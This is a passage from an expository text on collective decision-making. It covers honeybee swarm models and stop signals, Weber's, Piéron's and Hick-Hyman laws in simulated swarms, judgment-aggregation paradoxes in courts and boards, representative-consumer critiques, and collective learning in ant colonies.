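d(y_A − y_B) = [I_A − I_B + (w − λ)(y_A − y_B)] dt + noise.

If inhibition and leak are equally strong, the middle term disappears, leaving the drift-diffusion model with the difference in evidence as its drift. This model is statistically optimal, meaning that no other procedure reaches the same accuracy in less time on average. *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues, 2009) applied the same analysis to colonies and concluded that they might also make the best possible compromise between speed and accuracy.

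Figdor ranks a shared model of this kind highest among evidence for literal claims, but the result held only for a model of the colony in which scouts for one site convert scouts for the other directly to their own side. It did not establish whether real bees do this.

### How the comparison led to a discovery

Because inhibition between populations is important in neural models, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, looked for it in swarms. Biologists already knew that foragers use stop signals to discourage dances for dangerous food sources, but not whether scouts use them when choosing a home. Inhibition between scouts was therefore part of what Hesse calls the neutral analogy.

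The researchers filmed 40 dancing scouts on two swarms. Of these, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals, and they stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the signals began. On three more swarms, the signals came mostly near the end of a dance, even when the dance was long. This suggests that the signals cause scouts to stop dancing. If scouts received more signals only because they danced longer, signals should have become common much earlier in long dances.

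The team then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest cavities and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked at the other box and 24 from scouts marked at their own. Once a swarm had chosen and was preparing to leave, dancers received 185 from the other box's scouts and 210 from their own box's scouts. By then the signals were discouraging all dancing, which helps ensure that the scouts are back with the swarm when it takes off.

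Two further swarms had only one box to consider. During the choice, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. Four swarms is a small sample, but the difference is what one would expect if scouts use the signals against supporters of a rival site.

The discovery supported the comparison with brains but counted against the earlier model of the colony. Seeley and colleagues showed mathematically that if scouts lose interest by themselves, even very rarely, direct conversion leaves a swarm permanently divided between two equally good sites. A swarm also stays divided if scouts give stop signals to every dancer they meet. It reaches agreement only if scouts direct the signals mainly at dancers for the other site, and often enough.

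The commitment equation helps to explain why. When two sites are equally good, stop signals remove the same number of supporters from each, because both losses depend on x_A times x_B. The signals help by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, where the site that happens to be slightly ahead can recruit more of them. For two sites of quality v, solving the equation shows that the tie breaks when

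h/k > (2v + 1)/v².

h has to be more than three times k if v is 1, but only more than 0.44 times k if v is 5. A swarm with a fixed level of signalling can therefore stay undecided between two poor sites but quickly pick one of two good ones.

*A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* (Pais, Hogan and colleagues, 2013) reports the same pattern in a version of the model where the strength of stop signals does not depend on site quality. In one simulation, the swarm stayed tied between two poor sites until scouts found a third, better one, which it then chose. Waiting makes sense if something better may turn up. If nothing does, scouts could break the tie by signalling more strongly before the swarm uses up the honey its bees carried from the hive. The model also fits an experiment in which real swarms chose one good site over four mediocre ones. The standard drift-diffusion model cannot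 explain why a swarm would wait when both sites are poor, because it responds only to the difference between the options and so treats two poor sites like two good ones.

Pais and colleagues' model trades speed against accuracy in much the same way as the drift-diffusion model, but they found evidence that it does not reach the optimum under the settings they studied. So although the swarm and the neural model have a similar structure, we cannot assume that the swarm makes the best possible compromise.

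Agreement on one of two identical options does not show that a group works like a brain. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* (Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié, 2012) lists many simpler cases. Cockroaches gather under one of two identical shelters, tent caterpillars mostly eat from one of two identical food sources, and panicking ants crowd through one of two identical exits. These cases require only that early choices attract others. The stronger evidence for the comparison with brains is that it led researchers to a specific kind of inhibition in swarms.

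### Three laws of perception in a simulated swarm

Psychophysics is the study of how the strength of a stimulus relates to what an organism perceives. Reina and colleagues asked whether a colony choosing a nest would obey three laws that psychologists had established in people. They treated a nest's quality as the strength of the stimulus and the whole swarm's choice as the response. They simulated swarms rather than studying living bees. Each simulated swarm followed the commitment equation with some random variation, and they counted a site as chosen when 80% of the swarm supported it.

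Weber's law says that the smallest difference an organism can reliably detect is a constant fraction of the stimulus:

w = Δv / v̄,

where Δv is the smallest detectable difference and v̄ is the average strength of the two stimuli. If someone can just tell a weight of 100 grams from one of 102, they will need a difference of about 4 grams when the weights are around 200.

To test this, Reina and colleagues gave the simulated swarm two sites, varied their qualities in small steps, and ran the simulation 100 times for each pair of qualities. They defined the smallest detectable difference as the one at which the swarm chose the better site 75% of the time. This difference increased in proportion to average quality, in line with Weber's law. Larger swarms detected smaller differences, because random events matter less when there are more bees. For one fixed quality, the fitted curve gives a smallest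 detectable difference of about 2.9 for 10 bees, 0.7 for 100 and 0.17 for 1,000. Stronger signalling between bees made choices faster but less precise.

Piéron's law says that people respond faster to stronger stimuli, with the average response time RT falling as a power of the strength:

RT = av^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants. Later studies found that the law also holds when people choose between two options. The simulated swarm obeyed it when it had to choose between two, three or four equally good sites.

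The model practically guarantees this result. Doubling the quality of every site doubles the rates of discovery, recruitment and stop signalling, and halves the rate of abandonment, so we would expect the swarm to decide faster. Reina and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement may be a side effect of this kind of model. Earlier researchers showed that simple leaky accumulators always fit Piéron's law if they gather evidence at a speed proportional to the strength of the stimulus. The result therefore shows that the swarm model belongs to a large family of models, but it provides little evidence about whether swarms resemble brains in any more specific way.

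Biologists have found Weber's law in slime moulds and other single-celled organisms, as well as in fish, birds and mammals, so it is not specific to brains either. It can also describe the members of a colony without describing the colony as a whole. *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* found that single ants follow it when they respond to differences in trail scent concentration. *A common rule for decision-making in animal collectives across species* (2012) found that animals choosing where to go follow a similar rule when they respond to the number of others at each option, although the rule breaks down when the numbers are small. If a colony obeyed Weber's law, we would still have to find out whether this came from the interactions between its members or from each member's senses.

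### The number of options and the Hick-Hyman law

The Hick-Hyman law concerns how long people take when they have more options. It says that response time increases in proportion to the information I that a person has to process:

RT = sI,

where s is the time needed for one bit of information. In the classic experiments, a person sees one of n equally likely signals and presses the matching button. The information is then log₂(n), so doubling the number of signals adds a constant amount to the response time. If we leave out the time it takes to press the button, response times with 2, 4 and 8 options are in the ratio 1:2:3.

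Reina and colleagues gave their simulated swarm one site to find among up to 14 others, which were usually worse. The time to reach a decision rose exponentially with the number of sites, at a rate that depended on how similar the sites were and how strongly the bees signalled. With an illustrative rate of 0.5 per site, the times for 2, 4 and 8 sites would be in the ratio e¹:e²:e⁴, or about 1:2.7:20. A prediction for 8 options based on the classic experiments would be badly wrong for this swarm.

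Reina and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as agreeing with the Hick-Hyman law. They argue that the amount of information depends on the task. Psychologists have found tasks in which response time does not depend on the number of options, and others in which it rises logarithmically, linearly or exponentially. Choosing the best of several nests is more demanding than pressing the button that matches a light, because it involves evaluating every option. Reina and colleagues therefore assume that the amount of information rises exponentially with the number of sites.

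Appealing to the task is reasonable, but it makes the law very hard to refute. If the information term I can be any increasing function of n, the number of options, and we choose the function after seeing the response times, almost any system that slows down with more options will fit the law. To make the law testable again, we would need to calculate how much information a task requires before measuring how long it takes. Until then, the match between people and simulated swarms is loose, because both take longer when they have more options but the relation between time and number of options differs.

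A better argument for the comparison is that neural models of choosing the best of several options also predict that decision time rises non-linearly with the number of options. Because the swarm and the brain face the same problem here, an experiment could test the comparison. Researchers could ask people to choose the best of 2, 4 or 8 options, evaluating them one by one, and compare how response times change with the number of options in people and in the simulated swarm.

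Reina and colleagues also give reasons why real swarms might rarely face such long delays. Stronger signalling speeds up the decision, many equally good sites are unlikely to occur together in nature, and a swarm may consider only a few sites at once, much as people can keep only a few things in mind.

They then combine the last two laws into one:

RT = αv̄^(−β)e^(μn).

Here α, β and μ are constants unrelated to the rates in the commitment equation, and μ is larger when the sites are harder to tell apart. This equation is more useful for testing than the claim that swarms obey the Hick-Hyman law, because it specifically predicts an exponential rise.

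### Tests on living colonies

Reina and colleagues say that their results are predictions about bees and hold only for their choice of rates. They knew of only one attempt to find Weber's law in the choices of a real colony. The biologist Nigel Franks and his colleagues looked for it in house-hunting by the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* and, in results published in 2006, did not find it.

Reina and colleagues suggest that this is because rock ants recruit differently. As *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* explains, scouts in this genus lead nestmates to a new site slowly, one at a time, and wait longer before doing so if the site is poor. Once enough scouts are leading others to a site, they switch to carrying nestmates there, which is faster. Rock ant colonies often split between two similar nests and reunite later in the better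 one. A poor first decision therefore harms them less than it would harm a bee swarm, which has trouble staying together in flight if its scouts disagree. Natural selection may have put less pressure on the ants to get their first decision right.

This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result it explains. It would be more convincing if biologists compared several species and found Weber's law mainly in those where splitting harms the colony.

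Nobody appears to have tested the three laws on living honeybee swarms since 2018. One obstacle is the amount of data required. To test Weber's law for one swarm size and signalling level, Reina and colleagues did 100 runs for each pairing of 11 first-site qualities with 121 second-site qualities, a total of 133,100 decisions. A field experiment could use far fewer, but a swarm takes several days to decide and needs a new home only once, whereas psychologists can ask the same person to make hundreds of choices in an afternoon.

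One recent result on ants does not fit the accumulator models well. Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, offered colonies of *Temnothorax curvispinosus* pairs of nests that differed in one to three attributes. The attributes affected how accurately the colonies chose but not how long they took. In a simple accumulator model with a fixed threshold, a larger difference between the options should make the choice both more accurate and faster. Two nests that differ in more ways need not differ more in overall quality, so the experiment does not directly test any of the three laws. The result is still a reason to measure both accuracy and time before saying that a colony decides as a brain does.

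People and animals sometimes choose less well when they have too many options. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, note that ant colonies are less susceptible to this than lone ants. A single ant and its colony may therefore solve the same problem by different means.

Most other support for Weber's law in swarms also comes from models. *Consensus formation and relative stimulus perception in quality-sensitive, interdependent agent systems* (2024) found general agreement with the law in a different simulation inspired by honeybees. This suggests that the prediction does not depend on one set of equations, but it cannot show that bees behave as either model assumes.

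### Moving bees and fixed neurons

*Swarm cognition in honey bees* (Passino, Seeley and Visscher, 2008) lists several other similarities between swarms and vertebrate brains, including parallel processing and memory spread across many parts. But the parts and their connections are very different. In *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* (Gompper, Stone and colleagues, 2025), Amos Korman and Ofer Feinerman contrast the stable connections between particular neurons with the temporary, anonymous and noisy contacts between moving animals. Whether these differences matter depends on what we want to conclude from the comparison.

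A brain can store what it learns from a decision by strengthening or weakening particular connections between neurons, but a swarm has no lasting connections to change. Its scouts remember the sites they have visited, but they stop working as a decision-making system once the swarm has moved. So the similarity in how swarms and brains choose is no reason to expect swarms to improve with practice as people do.

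How bees meet also affects predictions about swarm size. The commitment equation assumes that every scout is equally likely to meet every other. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* points out that real honeybees contact only a few others in a given time, are spread out in space, and differ in how readily they respond. It also reports that their response to stop signals changes with colony size, whereas the simulations kept signalling strength constant across swarms of 10 and 1,000 bees. A hundredfold increase in size may therefore not improve a real swarm's precision by the same amount as in the simulations.

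Another difference is that each bee is a capable animal. Feinerman (2017) notes that social insects can move and make decisions by themselves, and that their brains closely resemble those of solitary insects. MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, used a model of evidence accumulation to study how individual honeybees choose. Unlike a neuron, a scout therefore makes her own decision about a nest site before she contributes to the swarm's.

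The equations treat each scout as simple, but Korman and Feinerman say we do not know whether animals in groups behave so simply or whether the models leave out much of what they do. We therefore cannot conclude, as is popular, that swarms show how intelligence can arise from simple parts. If a swarm chooses well, part of the reason may be that its scouts are good at judging cavities. To find out how much the interactions between scouts add, we would have to compare the swarm's choices with those of individual scouts.

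These differences matter less if we only want to explain how a system of many parts settles on one option. In a statement about the 2009 research, the University of Bristol noted that neurons are simple compared with insects, yet both brains and colonies can make reliable and efficient decisions. A population of scouts can gather support, lose it and suppress its rivals whether each scout is simple or clever.

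Sulis (2023), in *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics*, proposes going further and using insect colonies as stand-ins for nervous systems, because researchers can watch and manipulate ants far more easily than the cells of a human brain. He claims only that the two process information in similar ways, not that they work identically. This could work well for some questions, such as what happens when inhibition between two populations weakens. A researcher could remove some of the scouts that send stop signals, see whether the swarm takes longer to agree, and then look for a similar delay in a brain. But researchers would learn little from a swarm about how a brain changes with experience, because a swarm lacks the lasting connections that experience changes.

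## Checking whether a group's beliefs and preferences are consistent

A honeybee swarm has only one choice to make before it flies to its new home, but a court or a company makes many, and anyone who calls it an agent will expect those choices to be consistent with one another.

We expect an agent's beliefs and preferences to be consistent because we use them to predict what it will do. If a man believes both that the bank is open and that it is closed, we can't tell whether he will set out for it. Inconsistent preferences cause similar trouble. Suppose he prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Whichever drink he has, he would rather have one of the others, so he might pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with his original drink and three pennies less.

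People can be inconsistent and still be agents, but they usually try to resolve an inconsistency once they notice it. A group can also be inconsistent even when every member is consistent. A shared goal doesn't prevent this, since judges who all want to apply the law correctly may still disagree about the facts.

### Three judges and a contract

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses one of their cases, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

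| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly from his own view of the facts. But a majority accepts that there was a valid contract, a majority accepts that the defendant breached it, and a majority denies that he is liable. If the court adopted all three majority views, it would contradict the law it is supposed to apply.

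The court could instead vote only on liability, and the defendant would win by two votes to one. If it voted on the two premises and drew the conclusion from the results, he would lose. The same opinions lead to opposite verdicts because judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the contract and judges 2 and 3 form the majority on the breach, so only judge 3 accepts both premises and finds him liable.

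With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different one of these points. If they vote on the premises, each one passes by two votes to one and the group accepts the sacrifice, although all three employees oppose it.

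An inconsistency can also build up over months. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If a majority then refuses in September to spend less on other things, and the party has also ruled out borrowing, it cannot carry out all these decisions. Companies probably face this problem more often than the judges' version, because they rarely settle all the connected questions at one meeting.

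### Three directors and a cycle

A group's preferences can be inconsistent in a similar way, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose a company's three directors rank three uses for its spare cash.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | expand abroad | buy a rival | pay a dividend |
| Director 2 | buy a rival | pay a dividend | expand abroad |
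| Director 3 | pay a dividend | expand abroad | buy a rival |

Directors 1 and 3 prefer expanding abroad to buying a rival. Directors 1 and 2 prefer buying a rival to paying a dividend. Directors 2 and 3 prefer paying a dividend to expanding abroad. So the board's majority preferences are circular, like those of the man with the drinks, even though each director's own ranking is consistent.

If the board votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, the option that enters last always wins, so the chair can get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. A dividend decision recorded in the minutes is therefore better evidence of that order than of the company's preferences.

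The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't fully avoid the problem. With three or more options, only a rule that lets one member dictate the result can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how the members compare those two. In a companion paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments: Two Impossibility Results Compared* (2004), List and Pettit point out that Arrow's theorem does not apply straightforwardly to connected judgments like those of the three judges, so they proved a separate theorem for such cases.

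### The impossibility result for judgments

The theorem concerns any rule that turns the members' judgments into judgments of the group. List and Pettit ask three things of the rule.

1. It works for every possible combination of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are rational. They call this universal domain.
2. It treats the members alike, so that the result stays the same if members swap opinions with one another. They call this anonymity.
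3. It treats the questions alike. The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question. They call this systematicity.

They also require the group's judgments to be rational in three respects. The group must accept at least one of each proposition and its negation, must not accept both, and must accept any proposition before it that follows from its other judgments. They proved that no rule can meet all these conditions if a group of two or more people has to judge two separate propositions and also whether both are true.

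The proof for three members uses the propositions that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable. Each has exactly two supporters in the table above, so a rule that treats members alike and questions alike must accept all three or reject all three. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because the first two imply that he is liable. If the court rejects all three, it must accept that he is liable, since it has rejected the opposite. But he can be liable only if the contract was valid, which the court has also rejected.

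The argument extends to larger odd-numbered groups if we add people in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, because the three propositions still have equal support. In an even-numbered group, equal numbers can accept and deny that the defendant is liable. A rule that treats both answers alike must then accept both or neither.

Of the conditions, groups have most reason to question systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is demanding. The court can decide liability by answering the other two questions, so it is odd to insist that it settle all three in the same way.

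### What a group can give up

Real groups can keep their judgments consistent by giving up one of the conditions.

| What the group does | What it gives up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses the matter until opinions line up on a single scale | working for every combination of opinions | the opinions may not line up |
| Lets one person or a small board decide | treating members alike | most members lose their say |
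| Votes on premises and derives the conclusion | treating questions alike | members have to agree on what the premises are |
| Requires a very large majority | answering every question | the group often decides nothing |

Opinions line up on a single scale if the members could stand in one row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The members can still disagree a great deal. But if there is an odd number of them, the person in the middle is on the winning side of every majority vote, so the group's judgments match hers and are just as consistent.

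To guarantee consistency on k questions, a supermajority rule must require more than (k − 1)/k of the members to support each judgment the group accepts. The court has three questions, so it needs more than two thirds of its judges, or at least seven out of nine. Fewer than a third of the judges then oppose each accepted judgment, so at least one judge agrees with all of them. Because that judge is consistent, so is the court. But a court of three judges would need unanimity, and in the example it would not decide any of the questions.

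Voting on premises is more likely to produce an answer, and under this method the three judges hold the defendant liable. It works only if the premises are independent, so that any combination of answers to them makes sense. Members may also disagree about what counts as a premise. In the employees' company, for example, all three might be more certain that they should keep the pay rise than about the quality of the guard. They could then reasonably conclude that one of their majority votes on the premises was wrong. Pettit prefers to let the members see the inconsistency and discuss which judgment to give up.

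List and Pettit mention that a group could also accept contradictory judgments or refuse to draw the consequences of its judgments. They reject both options because it is hard to see how such judgments could guide what the group does.

### Whether the group has attitudes of its own

If the employees vote on each premise, their company accepts a pay sacrifice that none of them supports. List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude from cases like this that a rational group's judgment on a question must generally depend on what its members think about all the connected questions together, not just that one. The members' contributions still determine the group's judgments, but the group can hold a judgment that does not correspond to its members' own. List and Pettit think we should therefore treat some groups as agents with their own beliefs and goals.

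The employees' case also shows how this could help with prediction. Someone who asked each employee about the sacrifice would expect the company not to buy a guard, while someone who looked up what the company had decided about the danger, the guard and the cost would expect it to buy one.

Individualists reply that we can restate everything a group does as acts of its members. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig starts from sentences like "We lifted the piano", which can mean that each of us lifted it alone or that we lifted it together. In the second case, he says, each of us, and nobody else, contributed to a single lifting. This does not require an additional agent called "we".

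Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, applies this analysis to a version of the court case with three premises, where no judge thinks the defendant guilty but the court convicts him. Johannes Himmelreich had argued that nobody could restate the conviction as acts of the judges, because none of them found the defendant guilty. Ludwig answers that "find" has two meanings here. In one sense, a judge finds someone guilty if he concludes from the evidence that the person meets the legal criteria. The second sense is an official finding of guilt, which results from a procedure that takes several people, so no judge could make one alone. "The court found him guilty" means that there was an official finding to which each of the judges, and nobody else, contributed in the required way.

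Himmelreich also argued that the court convicts intentionally although no judge intends a conviction. According to Ludwig, every judge does intend it, because they have agreed to follow the procedure and each intends that they will together convict if each premise gets a majority and acquit if not. A judge can intend this and still think the evidence is too weak, much as a singer can intend that her choir perform a piece she voted against.

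This seems to be a good account of what the court does, but it doesn't show that no group is an agent. Ludwig discusses the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment in which the citizens of China jointly do the work of a human brain and control a body. Ludwig says that if having a mind depends only on how a system is organised, then the whole arrangement is a single agent. We don't need to restate its buttering toast as acts of the citizens, just as we don't need to restate a person's acts as acts of her molecules. We would still have to find out whether any actual company is organised this way.

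List and Pettit accept that groups consist of nothing but organised individuals. Against the individualist, they argue that we would explain groups badly if we described only the individuals, because two groups whose members hold identical opinions can reach different judgments. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that this argument is invalid. A group may believe things that few of its members believe, and its belief about one matter may depend on their opinions about others, but it doesn't follow that facts about the group are hard to reduce to facts about the members, or to predict from them. In the case of the three judges, for example, anyone who has the table and knows the procedure can work out the verdict. In practice, though, outsiders can often read a group's decisions but not its members' private opinions, so they may still predict more from the group's judgments.

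Moen (2024), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, notes that political theorists have usually drawn the opposite conclusion from the same problems of aggregation, namely that groups are not rational decision-makers and so not agents. Moen sides with them and stresses that members can vote strategically. Suppose the court votes on premises and judge 1 wants to prevent what he regards as a wrong verdict. He can vote that there was no valid contract, although he believes that there was. The court then rules by two votes to one that there was no valid contract, so the defendant is not liable. The court's judgments are consistent, but two of its three judges believe that there was a valid contract.

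Moen's objection depends on how the members behave, and no voting procedure can guarantee that they will be sincere. If they mostly vote as they believe, the group's recorded judgments are a good guide to what it will do next. But if they choose their votes to get the result they want, the members' aims are a better guide.

### Lone ants, whole colonies and a decoy

Biologists can test whether an ant colony's preferences stay the same when the options change, even though the colony keeps no record of its judgments. One method is to add a decoy, an option similar to one of the existing ones but clearly worse.

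Suppose 100 choosers split evenly between nests A and B, and 10 choose a decoy nest once it is added. If the decoy tells them nothing about A and B, the other 90 should still split evenly, 45 to each. If 60 choose B and only 30 choose A, B has become more popular although nothing about it has changed. This suggests that the choosers rate the nests by comparing them with one another instead of giving each a fixed value.

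Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave isolated ants and whole colonies of the genus *Temnothorax* the same difficult choice between two nests, with or without an unattractive decoy. The decoy changed the isolated ants' preference between the two nests but not the colonies'. Sasaki and Pratt had expected a difference because a colony divides the work of deciding among many ants. Most workers may see only one of the nests, and an ant that has never seen the decoy can't compare her nest with it. The colony then combines these separate assessments through recruitment and a quorum.

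An earlier experiment tested only colonies, not lone ants. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 colonies split roughly equally between two nests, A and B. This didn't change when the researchers added decoys, such as a nest similar to B but even brighter inside (these ants dislike bright nests). But an even split among only 26 colonies has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points, so this experiment could have missed a small effect. The 2011 experiment is more convincing because the lone ants did respond to the decoy, which shows that the decoy could change an ant's preference.

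A group can be consistent and still choose badly. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds single ants beat colonies at easy choices* reports that colonies do better than single ants when two nests are closely matched, but worse when one is obviously better. A likely reason is that recruitment can amplify an early mistake. If the first few scouts find the worse nest, they may bring others there before another ant reports the better one. A lone ant that visits both nests can pick the better one.

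Sasaki and colleagues later investigated whether a lone ant compares the nests directly while a colony evaluates them in parallel. If so, a colony may be consistent because most of its members don't know the alternatives. The colony's consistency is good evidence that we can describe the whole as having stable preferences between nests, but not that each ant has them or that the colony understands its options better than an ant does.

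### Whether a market has preferences

Economists often treat all the consumers in a country as one "representative consumer", who ranks all possible combinations of goods and buys the best one she can afford. On this model, "the market wants smaller cars" could be a claim about her ranking. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this treatment is not legitimate, partly because consumers who each choose consistently may make inconsistent choices as a group.

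Suppose Ann and Ben each have 12 euros a week for bread and milk. Ann always buys six litres of milk first and spends the rest on bread. Ben always buys six loaves first and spends the rest on milk. In week 1 a loaf costs 1 euro and a litre of milk costs 2. In week 2 the prices are swapped.

| | Week 1: bread 1, milk 2 | Week 2: bread 2, milk 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 loaves, 6 litres | 3 loaves, 6 litres |
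| Ben | 6 loaves, 3 litres | 6 loaves, 0 litres |
| Together | 6 loaves, 9 litres | 9 loaves, 6 litres |

Suppose a single shopper spends Ann and Ben's combined 24 euros each week. In week 1 she buys 6 loaves and 9 litres, although 9 loaves and 6 litres would have cost only 21 euros. In week 2 she buys 9 loaves and 6 litres, although 6 loaves and 9 litres would have cost only 21 euros. She has chosen each combination over the other, so no fixed ranking can explain her purchases, even though Ann's and Ben's own preferences never changed.

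In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out how general this problem is. Consider people who own some goods and trade them for others. A person's excess demand at prices p is what she would like to have at those prices minus what she already owns. Adding this up over everyone gives the excess demand of the whole economy, Z(p). If each person has standard textbook preferences, Z has three properties:

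- it is continuous, so it does not jump when prices change slightly;
- p · Z(p) = 0, which means that the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell;
- Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive λ, so only relative prices matter.

These are the only properties that carry over from individuals to the whole economy. Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, we can find a set of textbook consumers whose total excess demand matches it at all prices above some small minimum. The demand for bread could therefore rise, fall and rise again as bread becomes more expensive. There may also be many sets of prices at which supply equals demand, so "the price the market wants" may not refer to a single price. The economy need not return to any of these sets of prices after a disturbance.

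Making people more alike does not solve this. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that the result still holds when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income. Jackson and Yariv found in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative with the same structure of preferences as the population exists only under strong restrictions on individual preferences.

These theorems show only how irregular a market's demand can be. Greater variety among consumers can make total demand more regular. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even if some individuals' demand does not. Kirman considers that income distribution unrealistic but the line of research promising. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that if preferences are varied enough, total demand can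 be regular even when individuals do no more than stay within their budgets. Regular demand is weak evidence that a market has preferences, because it can arise from consumers who do not have consistent preferences themselves.

Kirman's other main criticism is that a representative consumer's preferences can conflict with those of the people she represents, even when her choices match their total purchases. In 1984 Michael Jerison gave a numerical example in which two people both prefer one situation while their representative prefers the other. A government that chose what the representative prefers would make both people worse off. The representative may also stop matching the group when a policy changes. For example, stricter rules on borrowing to buy shares affect only some investors, so we may need a different representative afterwards.

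Someone who says "the market wants lower interest rates" should explain what this means in terms of actual people or prices. It might mean that share prices would rise if the central bank cut rates, which we can check. The speaker should not imply that the market ranks possible policies, or that a rate cut would satisfy the people who trade in it.

A market can still pool information. In an example the economist Friedrich Hayek gave in 1945, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it without having to know why it is scarce. Similarly, a contract that pays 1 euro if a merger goes ahead may trade at 70 cents because some traders know about the companies' finances and others know about the regulator. The price combines what they know, but it also depends on how much money they have and how much risk they will accept. We therefore can't treat it as exactly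 a 70% probability, and perhaps none of the traders believes that figure.

Traders can also profit when related prices are inconsistent. Suppose a second contract pays 1 euro if the merger fails. If the two contracts cost 55 and 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and receive 1 euro whatever happens. Such buying will push the prices up until they add up to about 1 euro. Nobody earns a similar profit by making Ann's and Ben's combined shopping consistent. A market's prices may therefore behave somewhat like a consistent set of beliefs even though its demand does not fit a consistent set of preferences.

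### Checking a particular group

1. Find the decision procedure. Write down what each member contributes and how the contributions produce a result for the whole group. This may be a vote, a chain of approvals, or scouts gathering at a nest. Then ask whether a different procedure would have produced a different result from the same opinions. If so, quote the decision together with the procedure. If nothing combines the contributions into one decision, as with a country's weekly shopping, a total is not yet a choice.

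2. Look for reversals. With animals, researchers can add a decoy or repeat the choice. With a committee, one can ask whether the result would survive a different order of votes. With a company, it is usually more practical to compare decisions made months apart, for example a promise to expand with the budget that followed. Before concluding that the company changed its mind, check whether the facts changed.

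3. Ask who repairs them. Suppose a finance director notices that the company's plans don't add up and sends them back to the board. If her successor would have to do the same, the company has a way of keeping its own judgments consistent. If one dominant shareholder settles every conflict according to her own wishes, her preferences probably explain the company's decisions better than any the company has. And if inconsistencies remain for years and nobody has the job of dealing with them, we should predict the company's next decision from the people who will make it.

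## Judging claims of group intelligence, awareness and responsibility

A group can make consistent judgments without learning, awareness or responsibility, which people also attribute to groups. A company, for example, can do this by sending inconsistent plans back to its board. The evidence is strongest for learning, which we can measure by timing a group's performance, and weakest for awareness, which nobody knows how to measure in a group.

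### Whether the colony learned or its ants did

Rock ant colonies get faster at moving to a new nest with repeated moves, as Langridge, Franks and Sendova-Franks found in *Improvement in collective performance with experience in ants* (2004). The researchers ruled out a coincidental change in the ants' development and a general rise in arousal as explanations. The improvement disappeared if too much time passed before the next move, but tended to last longer in colonies that had already moved several times. If a rat behaved like this in a maze, we would say that it had learned and then forgotten.

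In a second experiment, described in *How experienced individuals contribute to an improvement in collective performance in ants*, Langridge, Sendova-Franks and Franks marked individual workers. They found that ants which had carried nestmates or brood in the previous move started earlier in the next one and usually carried more than ants without that experience. Biro, Sasaki and Portugal (2016), in *Bringing a Time–Depth Perspective to Collective Animal Behaviour*, add that the division of labour between scouts and other workers did not change. They conclude that each ant learned from her own actions, and expect turnover among workers to limit how far such improvements could build up.

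Collet, Morford and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of collective learning*, count any consistent improvement in a group's performance at a repeated task as collective learning. In this sense the colony did learn, and the times of its earlier moves are all someone needs to predict how long its next one will take. Collet and colleagues deliberately leave open what changed inside the group. Members may each get better at the task, learn how to respond to one another, or come to complement one another, and they attribute the ants' improvement mainly to the first. They also say that the colonies got better at picking the better of two sites, although Biro and colleagues had written that such an improvement had yet to be established.

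A group whose members complement one another can learn something that none of them has learned. Collet and colleagues describe a simulation in which two neural networks (programs that adjust themselves after each trial) each proposed a direction, and the pair travelled in the average of the two. If the right direction was 90 degrees, one network might settle on 70 and the other on 110. The pair would then go the right way, although either network alone would have gone wrong. McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, make a similar point about a rat that learns to press a lever for food. None of its cells has both touched the lever and received the food, so only the rat as a whole can connect the two.

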